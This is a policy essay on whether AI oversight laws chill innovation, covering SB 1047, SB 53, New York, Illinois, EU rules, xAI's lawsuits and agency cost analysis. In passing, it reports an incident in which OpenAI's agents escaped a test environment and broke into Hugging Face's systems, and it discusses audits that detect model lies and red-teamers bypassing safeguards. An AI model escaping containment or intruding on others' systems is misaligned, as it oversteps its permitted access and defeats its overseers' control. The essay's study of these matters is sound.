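The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Li point by point in *Dear Fei-Fei*, noting that the bill did not require developers to predict every use. It required reasonable safeguards against a short list of severe harms, and companies had already promised much of this voluntarily at meetings at the White House and in Seoul. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued in Fortune (2024) that the bill would help long-term innovation by encouraging safety research.

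Opponents had also warned that companies would leave California. Fortune (2024) reported that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called this a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company offering its services to Californians, wherever it was based. That is a good answer to the threat of moving offices, but not to the worry about open weights, since a company can avoid the liability by not publishing them.

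Wiener amended the bill in August 2024, removing the penalty of perjury and substituting a board for the proposed agency that Ng had criticised. The amendments also made anyone who spent at least $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result. The final bill only required developers to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, which dealt with most of Li's objection to the kill switch.

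The objection about modified copies was harder to resolve. Someone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model for far less than $10 million, and the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care to guard against this. Law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that open-source developers would find it essentially impossible to track others' changes, and that the burden would remain significant despite the amendments.

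The bill's effect on releases would have depended on what courts considered reasonable care. If courts had required only careful testing before release, most developers could have published their models' weights. If courts had ruled that it is never reasonable to publish the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon, the bill would have stopped some releases, which supporters would have called intended deterrence.

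### Why did Newsom veto it?

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, for different reasons from those open-weight developers had given. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be equally dangerous, so the bill might give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it for something risky.

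When he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public, but he mentioned neither open-weight models nor liability for other people's modifications. He also agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Opponents of AI rules can fairly cite the veto as a rejection of the bill's approach. But like the Fifth Circuit's decision on court filings, it did not establish that the rule would have deterred anyone.

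Economic Security California Action, the bill's co-sponsor, said in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that Newsom had forfeited the country's most promising opportunity for responsible guardrails.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice and made Li one of its three leaders. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach called "trust but verify" and took no position on any particular bill. Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow the report.

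### What did California, New York and Illinois enact instead?

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to Brookings, they must review it every year and, before releasing a frontier model, publish a report on the model's abilities, intended uses and risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public.

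SB 53 still selects models by size, which was Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047. It differs more from SB 1047 in what it requires of developers. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to publish or report required information, or for violating the developer's own framework. SB 53 does not hold a developer responsible for harm caused by a copy of its model that someone else has altered.

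The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's SB 53. New York initially passed an audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

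Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Greenberg Traurig reports that auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest. They check whether the developer substantially complies with the act, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report.

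All four measures require developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, but they differ in other ways.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bar on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | No | No |
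| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |

Some people who usually distrust regulation support these laws. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard. An Anthropic official told Illinois legislators that companies like his should report incidents and disclose their safety frameworks and assessments, according to Beecher Local's *Illinois AI regulations have mild industry support, could draw federal ire* (2026).

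The state laws also have nearly identical definitions, so a developer can reuse most of its work from one state in the next. This weakens the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, at least for frontier models. But the American Consumer Institute's *The AI Terrible Ten* describes state and local AI rules as a "regulatory briar patch of fear-based laws".

SB 53 seems unlikely to deter developers, partly because it requires so little of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could comply by declaring that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they don't matter. A company can also abandon a commitment by publishing a new policy, although it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. Illinois has the same rule, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts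 AI Safety Law* (2026).

The law also carries a risk other than withheld models, because it gives cautious companies a reason to make vaguer promises. A developer that promises to test every model for 30 days can be fined if it stops after 20, while one that promises only "appropriate testing" is fairly safe. The Cooley lawyers similarly advised companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public.

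### Have developers kept releasing models?

The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation unless they pose systemic risks. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate their safety and report incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

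Companies have continued to release frontier models under these rules. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Companies have also kept publishing open-weight models. The French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model in late October, according to The Next Web, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, according to The Rundown AI.

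These releases are good evidence that SB 53 and the European duties have not stopped frontier development. They don't test the forecasts about SB 1047, because it never became law and the laws that replaced it lack the liability its critics feared most. They also don't show how compulsory state audits would affect frontier developers, because Illinois won't require one until 2028.

A count of releases can also miss a loss. Suppose a company planned to publish ten models with open weights, but its lawyers persuaded it to keep two on its own servers. All ten would still appear in a list of releases, although researchers could not download those two. The company might also release a model on time but remove a useful feature. Growth can hide a loss too. If the industry released 60 models one year and 100 the next, after a rule took effect, the count would show an increase even if the industry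 would have released 110 without the rule.

No developer appears to have publicly blamed California's SB 53 for a decision to withhold a model, and this is the best clue to the law's effect. Developers would have good reason to publicise such a case, since they have been quick to name the laws that they say delayed their products in Europe, and some lobbied hard against the state bills. A large effect on releases is therefore unlikely, but a company could have abandoned a project without anyone outside hearing about it.

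### Which laws delayed AI products in Europe?

Europe offers a better test because researchers can compare when a model became available there and in the United States. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* made this comparison for 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK.

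The study's 68 cases include about 41 in the EU and 26 in Britain. The study tentatively attributes 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support. It relies on public information, so companies may sometimes have blamed a regulator for a product that wasn't ready.

*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports on a study that found data protection law caused most of the regulatory delays, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any releases. This finding offers limited reassurance, because the act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the study period and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The researchers cautioned that enforcement might create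 barriers later.

In 2024 Meta postponed AI services in Europe after Ireland's data protection regulator questioned its plan to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts (Taylor Wessing, 2024). CEPA reports that Meta also withheld a Llama model that could handle images, audio and video, citing the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

Data protection law restricts what companies may do with people's information, so these cases are poor evidence against a duty to disclose. If the law barred Meta from training on certain posts without a proper legal basis, a delay while Meta found one was intended deterrence. But if the training was lawful and Meta waited only because nobody would confirm that, uncertainty kept a useful model from Europeans, which is close to a chilling effect. The researchers suspected that uncertainty mattered. Britain has broadly similar data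 protection law but had fewer delays, probably because its regulators enforced the law less aggressively and explained it sooner.

Delays also became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. Clearer guidance may have helped, but the companies had also become larger and more eager to sell their products everywhere.

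The cause of a delay can be hard to identify, as with Apple's new Siri AI assistant. In June 2026 Apple said it would not offer the assistant to iPhone and iPad users in the EU when it launched elsewhere, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals equal access. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports Apple's claim that the European Commission's reading of the law would give rival assistants direct access to users' data without essential protections. Apple had proposed introducing its own solution over 18 months.

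The Commission replied that "absolutely nothing" in the law prevented the launch, and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption. Both sides agree that Apple wanted more time and did not get it, but they disagree about whether it could have complied safely at once, which outsiders can't easily judge. Either way, the dispute was about competition, and a rule requiring Apple to publish a safety report would not have caused it.

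Some developers have released their models despite the AI Act's disclosure duties, but disclosed too little. When enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* gave most of the published training-data summaries a C for transparency and lower grades for usefulness. If a model is on sale without a summary, the rule didn't stop its release. Lawyers in Canada's Federal Court likewise carried on without making full declarations.

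Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities, then released a more restricted version, Fable 5, to the public. Three days later the US government ordered both offline worldwide, citing a claimed jailbreak, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). The 2026 withdrawal had nothing to do with transparency rules. GovAI researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

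### What oversight do developers accept voluntarily?

In December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The lack of finished standards, which was part of Tomkowitz's objection to New York City's bills, did not deter six of the largest companies in the industry from making this voluntary promise.

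Companies can accept a voluntary promise more easily because they can help define it and face no fine for falling short. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed one such promise, a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and leading developers, as a path towards self-regulation. Companies may also accept some oversight now because they hope to avoid stricter laws later.

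Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by letting outsiders work inside their companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work at the bank they supervise. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

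OpenAI announced similar arrangements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements undermine the claim that a frontier developer can't operate while being audited. They are much weaker evidence about small companies, which may not have the staff to answer an auditor's questions. They are also much weaker evidence about audits whose scope a government decides, because a developer may willingly admit an evaluator it chose but still fear one who can ask about anything.

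A company that sets the terms of an investigation can keep it narrow. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three researchers conducted it over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could ask only seven questions, all agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

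SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach either. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. A narrow definition spares companies from reporting trivial faults, but this one excluded an incident that most people would expect a safety law to cover.

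Companies resist giving auditors full access partly because it could expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit to test how much access auditors need. Asking more questions and using more computing power helped more than seeing the model's inner workings when estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Inside access was decisive for catching a developer that secretly replaced its model's real answers. Access to one internal layer provided most of the benefit in detecting lies by four large language models, and further access added little.

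The audits of fairness and manipulation used small models that the researchers had built, so the exact results may not apply to a frontier developer. But they suggest a way to reduce the fear of audits without abandoning them. A regulator checking for discrimination could ask for thousands of test answers without seeing the company's most valuable secrets, while one investigating suspected cheating would need to look inside the model.

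### Can companies and governments frighten their critics?

People who study AI can also give up lawful, useful work because they fear the consequences. Safety researchers often have to try to get around a model's safeguards, which developers' terms of service usually forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that some researchers feared losing their accounts or being sued for doing or publishing this work.

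The image company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether its software reproduced scenes from films, according to a 2024 article he wrote with Gary Marcus in IEEE Spectrum. Southen was testing for copyright problems, but someone testing for dangerous medical advice could be banned in the same way.

Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, under which a company would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who acted in good faith and reported flaws responsibly. The company could still ban an ordinary user who was trying to build a weapon. The evidence for a chilling effect consists of researchers' fears and a few suspensions, which don't show how many studies they abandoned. But a safe harbour would place little burden on developers, so it needs less proof than a rule that could delay a model.

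Employees have even more to lose. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those promises. The next month, current and former employees of leading AI companies argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistle-blower laws gave them too little protection, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

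A worker who might lose $1 million in shares by warning the public, and gain nothing personally, has a strong reason to keep quiet even if the warning is true and lawful. An oversight rule can reduce this chilling effect. SB 53 forbids large developers to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and Illinois also creates confidential channels for reporting. But SB 53's new protection covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices the same problem must rely on more general laws.

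CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed state laws on frontier AI out of concern about overregulation and its chilling effects. But critics have also accused federal officials of chilling developers' speech. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute about military uses of Claude. Noble and McSherry, lawyers at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argue in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (2026) that the Pentagon's actions were unconstitutional. Londono's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk.

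Sanctions of this kind could frighten a company more than SB 53 does, because a developer can read in the law which incidents it must report but can't predict which public statement will anger an official. The sanctions did not silence Anthropic, which challenged the Pentagon in court, but smaller companies that depend on government contracts may be less willing to take that risk.

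## How do judges and agencies weigh a claimed chilling effect?

When someone claims that a rule has a chilling effect, an American judge first asks whether that person has a right to sue, and then how strong a reason the government needs for the rule. An agency tries to add up the rule's costs and benefits. Both often have to decide with little evidence that the rule has deterred anyone, so the result tends to depend on which side has to prove its case.

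### Is fear enough to bring a lawsuit?

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which means a real or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that fear alone is not such an injury. The Army had been collecting information about civilians' political activities, much of it from newspapers and public meetings. Arlo Tatum and other activists said this discouraged people from speaking out, but they couldn't show that the Army had done anything to them. The Court dismissed their case five to four. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a "subjective 'chill'" could not take the place of a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one.

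In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that let the government intercept the messages of foreigners abroad. They said they already had to fly overseas to talk to their foreign contacts in person. They lost too, again by five to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that people can't create standing "by inflicting harm on themselves based on their fears". The programme was secret until Edward Snowden's documents appeared a few months later, so the plaintiffs could not show that the government was listening to them.

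Companies can meet this test more easily than their customers can. Burger noted in *Laird* that successful plaintiffs in earlier cases had faced government power that was "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory", and a disclosure duty is compulsory for the company it binds. When Elon Musk's xAI sued California over a law on AI training data, the state argued that xAI lacked standing. Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI had published a limited disclosure and plainly wanted to disclose nothing more, and California would not promise not to enforce the law against it.

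The people a chilling-effect argument aims to protect therefore rarely appear in court. Suppose a new logging duty makes a man stop asking a chatbot about his drinking. He has lost something useful, but the duty falls on the chatbot's owner, and a court following *Clapper* would probably treat his silence as his own choice. The company can argue on his behalf, though it has its own reasons to oppose the rule. A chilling effect can also be real even if the plaintiffs lose on standing, since the lawyers in *Clapper* may well have changed how they worked.

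### How strong a reason does the government need?

When the government makes a company publish information about its products, it is regulating the company's speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts may use.

| Test | When courts use it | What the rule must do |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | Relate reasonably to a substantial public interest, without being unjustified or unduly burdensome |
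| *Central Hudson* | Other regulation of commercial speech | Directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other laws that dictate what someone says | Serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it |

Most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer*, and few laws of any kind survive strict scrutiny, so the choice of test often decides the case.

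In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer's advertisements told injured women that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose that they might still owe court costs. It added that an unduly burdensome disclosure requirement might violate the First Amendment "by chilling protected commercial speech". If Ohio had demanded a page of warnings in every small advertisement, an honest lawyer might have stopped advertising. A court applying the lenient test can therefore still consider a chilling effect, but the burden has to be out of proportion to the rule's purpose.

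*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the choice of test harder to predict. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to this notice, partly because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". California also required unlicensed centres to disclose that they were unlicensed, and the Court rejected that rule even under *Zauderer*. California had the burden of proof and had shown only a hypothetical problem. The rule also burdened the centres, because a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

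Companies now argue that many kinds of facts are controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold trace the resulting rulings in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In 2019 the court upheld a city rule requiring shops to warn customers about phone radiation. It later rejected cancer warnings for two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the risk. In 2024 it applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a requirement that online services assess the risks their products pose to children, because this forced them to give opinions.

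Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may, without saying so, be more comfortable with disclosures that tell people how a product works than with those that make a company call its own product harmful. If so, a law requiring a developer to disclose how much data it used is legally safer than one requiring it to say how dangerous its model is. That would be awkward for AI safety laws such as California's SB 53, because a developer's judgment of its model's risks is among the most useful things it could publish.

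### Why did xAI fail to block California's training-data law?

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including who owns the data, roughly how much there is, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. The law exempts a few systems, such as those used solely for security or for flying aircraft.

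xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on 29 December 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order stopping the state from enforcing the law against it during the case. It made three constitutional claims: the law took its trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak, and was too vague to follow.

xAI's lawyers made the chilling-effect argument as part of its vagueness claim. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), they wrote that a developer could not know whether its summary "must be 100 words or 100 pages". Developers might therefore disclose more than the law required, or drop datasets they feared California would consider biased. Dropping data would be a real loss if the data were lawful and useful. But xAI named no dataset that anyone had dropped, and its own conduct suggests a different response. The day after suing,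 it posted a short disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets.

Losing a trade secret is a different harm from a chilling effect. If a rival copied xAI's choice of data, xAI would lose money because it had obeyed the law, even if it didn't fear penalties. The two harms can still have a similar result, because a company that can't keep its sources secret has less reason to search for unusual ones.

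Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He found that xAI's trade-secret argument described the industry instead of xAI itself. Its complaint argued that differences between companies' datasets matter, but never alleged that xAI's own datasets were unique or unusually large. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Describing a secret in enough detail to protect it could give it away, but courts can avoid much of that risk by sealing documents.

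According to PPC Land, Bernal addressed vagueness by noting that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty, and that an open-ended list of topics can still give fair warning. xAI had also asked whether the law covered systems licensed from other companies, but it did not allege that it ran any.

Bernal took the speech claim more seriously. xAI wanted strict scrutiny and argued that the law's real purpose was to root out bias. Bernal found that this language came from a supporter's testimony and appeared nowhere in the law. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare AI products. He was reluctant to use *Zauderer* for a law that did not correct misleading advertising, so he chose *Central Hudson*. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information, but thought it too early to say whether the law required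 more disclosure than necessary.

An injunction requires a likelihood of winning, and Judge Bernal concluded that xAI had shown only "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026). He left the law in force for now, without finding it constitutional or deciding whether it deters anyone.

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supported California. Its brief, which it describes in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues for a relaxed test when a law gives the public accurate information about commercial products. The institute's position is a useful reminder that people who care about free speech don't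 all regard forced disclosure as a threat to it.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The judges are deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief, and the trial court has paused proceedings until they rule. In *xAI v. Bonta*, Simpson (2026) thinks the case could invalidate or "defang" transparency laws across the country.

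A small developer might have a better chilling-effect argument than xAI. Popular AI points out that AB 2013 has no size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models, and that it covers free systems and people who substantially modify someone else's system. Suppose a student retrains an open-weight model to answer questions about local birds. She may not know what the original developer trained it on, and she can't hire a lawyer to tell her how much she has to find out, so she might decide not to publish her version. Large companies have less to worry about, as OpenAI and xAI have both published summaries that list only broad groups of sources.

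### What happened to Colorado's AI Act?

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, SB 24-205. It would have required developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as tools for choosing job applicants, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. They would also have had to run risk-management programmes, carry out impact assessments and notify the people affected. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many technology companies predicted that the law would make businesses avoid Colorado.

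xAI sued on 9 April 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), it argued that the law would make developers abandon the search for objective truth and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. The Justice Department joined xAI's side two weeks later. It had never before intervened in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

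The federal complaint predicts that a company afraid of liability will adjust its system until differences between groups disappear, even though no court has found those differences unlawful. For example, a lender might discard an accurate measure of credit risk because applicants from one group score lower on it. Discarding it would be a chilling effect if the measure was lawful, but the law would be working as intended if the measure was a disguised way of excluding the group.

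No court decided which was more likely. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement that the state would not enforce the law for the time being, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It drops the risk-management programmes and impact assessments. From January 2027, a company must instead tell people when an automated tool will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the tool's role within 30 days, let them correct false data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. Developers and users must keep compliance records for three years.

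Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the original law, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) by Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that also represents xAI in its California case. That is an objection to compliance costs. The original law never took effect, so nobody can test the prediction that companies would have avoided the state.

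The lawsuit is still pending. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, notes that the replacement law removes many of the provisions xAI challenged, which may leave little to argue about. xAI can ask for an injunction until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing the detailed rules, but it had not done so by mid-November 2026. The state has agreed not to pursue any violation that occurs before the court rules on that request or in the two weeks after the ruling. The new law could therefore take effect in January without anyone being able to enforce it.

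### How do agencies count uses that people give up?

The Paperwork Reduction Act has long required American agencies to estimate the time and money people will spend producing, keeping and supplying the information the agencies ask for. An agency can time people filling in a form, but it can't use that method to measure a chilling effect, such as a shopkeeper's decision not to install a chatbot because of a rule.

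Suppose an agency makes businesses keep records of what their chatbots tell customers, and expects this to prevent $15 million of harm a year. If 5,000 businesses each spend 20 hours on it at $60 an hour, the paperwork costs

5,000 × 20 × $60 = $6 million

and the agency reports a net gain of $9 million. Now suppose that another 250 businesses take down harmless chatbots, each worth $40,000 a year to the business and its customers. That costs $10 million, which turns the gain into a loss of $1 million.

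The same difficulty favours deregulation when an agency repeals a rule. Developers can estimate how many hours they will save, but nobody knows which errors the rule would have prevented. The HTI-5 savings estimate, for example, leaves out what hospitals lose when the model cards are removed.

The main federal guidance on regulatory analysis is the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4. The Biden administration rewrote it in 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version. That version counts losses to consumers and producers among a rule's costs, so the analysis should include uses of AI that a rule deters. When an agency can't quantify an effect, it should describe the effect, explain why it can't measure it and discuss the strength of the evidence.

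The circular also recommends a break-even calculation, like the one for the profession that used AI 1,000 times. In the chatbot example, the break-even point is

$9 million ÷ $40,000 = 225 businesses

The agency can then ask whether 225 businesses are likely to take down a harmless chatbot to avoid 20 hours of record-keeping. People who disagree about the rule may still agree that 2,000 would be implausible or that 20 would be unsurprising. With AI, often nobody can estimate the harm prevented either, and the method works less well because the break-even point then depends on another guess.

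Unlike the circular, Trump's order tells agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and it limits the total cost of new rules without counting their benefits. Even if an agency showed that a logging duty would prevent far more harm than it costs, the agency would still have to offset that cost with savings elsewhere.

### Why did the European Union postpone its high-risk duties?

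The EU AI Act's requirements for most high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026. In July 2025 the leaders of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules would hold back European AI. The European Commission proposed a delay that November.

The Commission's main evidence was that the preparations were late. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and some countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the duties. The act presumes that a company following an official standard has met the corresponding duty. Without a standard, the maker of a hiring tool has to decide for itself how accurate the tool must be, and may find out years later that a regulator disagrees. Tomkowitz made the same objection to New York City's bills.

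The Commission also estimated that its package of digital reforms would save companies up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That estimate covers only paperwork and includes savings from changes to data and cybersecurity rules. The Commission published a staff analysis instead of a full impact assessment, and its case did not depend on showing that anyone had withheld a useful system.

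More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the wider package as a rollback of digital rights. Europe's data protection authorities accepted the need for simpler rules, but in January 2026 they warned that a delay could weaken people's protection while AI was spreading quickly. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. They had a strong case, because a company doesn't need a technical standard for accuracy to tell a job applicant that software is ranking her.

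A delay also has a lasting effect, because the act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale during the delay may therefore escape the duties for years.

The Commission proposed that the duties start soon after it confirmed that the standards were ready, or by final deadlines if they weren't. Parliament and the member states removed that condition and made the deadlines fixed start dates. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Companies can plan for a fixed date more easily, but the standards may not be finished in time.

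The decision supports the claim that a duty is harder to obey when nobody has explained how to obey it. It is poor evidence that logging or documentation scares companies away from AI, because the legislators never had to decide whether it does.

### Who should have to prove the effect?

In all these disputes there was little evidence of deterrence, and the side that had to produce evidence generally lost. xAI had to show that it would probably win and didn't, so California's law stayed in force. In *NIFLA*, California had to justify its notice and couldn't. The US health department treated the lack of evidence that anyone read model cards as a point against the cards, but it did not have to name a tool that the cards had kept off the market.

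There is a good argument for placing the burden of proof on a rule's opponents. A company knows which products it has abandoned and why, while the government can only guess. The company also gains from exaggerating, since a prediction is easy to make and may free it from an expensive duty. An oversight rule leaves the activity legal, so it seems fair to ask why anyone would give it up. Bernal's complaint about hypotheticals shows that even a well-funded opponent may offer few details unless pressed for them.

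Those who favor placing the burden of proof on the government argue that the people a rule deters are scattered, and many don't know that others are deterred too. A small clinic that decides against an AI translation tool because of the paperwork won't write to a regulator about it. The government can survey such clinics, or try the rule in one region first. It also chose the rule's wording, so it can best explain why a milder version wouldn't work.

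Splitting the burden seems better than placing it all on one side. Judges and agencies can reasonably expect opponents to identify a specific harmless use and explain how the rule endangers it, which is easy for anyone with a real example. The Institute for Justice did this with its examples of the careful lawyer and BriefCatch. The government should then have to explain why a narrower rule can't protect that use. Neither side would have to prove how many people the rule deters, which usually nobody knows in advance.

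### What can policymakers do short of dropping a rule?

A rule can deter harmless uses through compliance costs, the disclosure penalty or legal exposure. Each change below reduces some of these deterrents but has its own drawback.

| Change to the rule | Deterrent it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower trigger | All three, for the uses it leaves out | Some harmful uses escape, and people argue about the boundary |
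| Named responsible person | The disclosure penalty, since nobody has to mention AI | Readers don't know which work to check more closely |
| Confidential reporting | The disclosure penalty and legal exposure | The public and injured people learn less |
| Size threshold | Compliance costs for small organisations | Small organisations can do harm, and some may avoid growing |
| Safe harbour | Legal exposure for people who meet its conditions | People may meet the conditions on paper and take no further care |
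| Phased enforcement | Legal exposure while the rule is new and unclear | Harm continues in the meantime, and companies may lobby for more delay |
| Expiry date with review | Fear that a mistaken rule will be permanent | A useful rule may lapse, and companies may put off complying |

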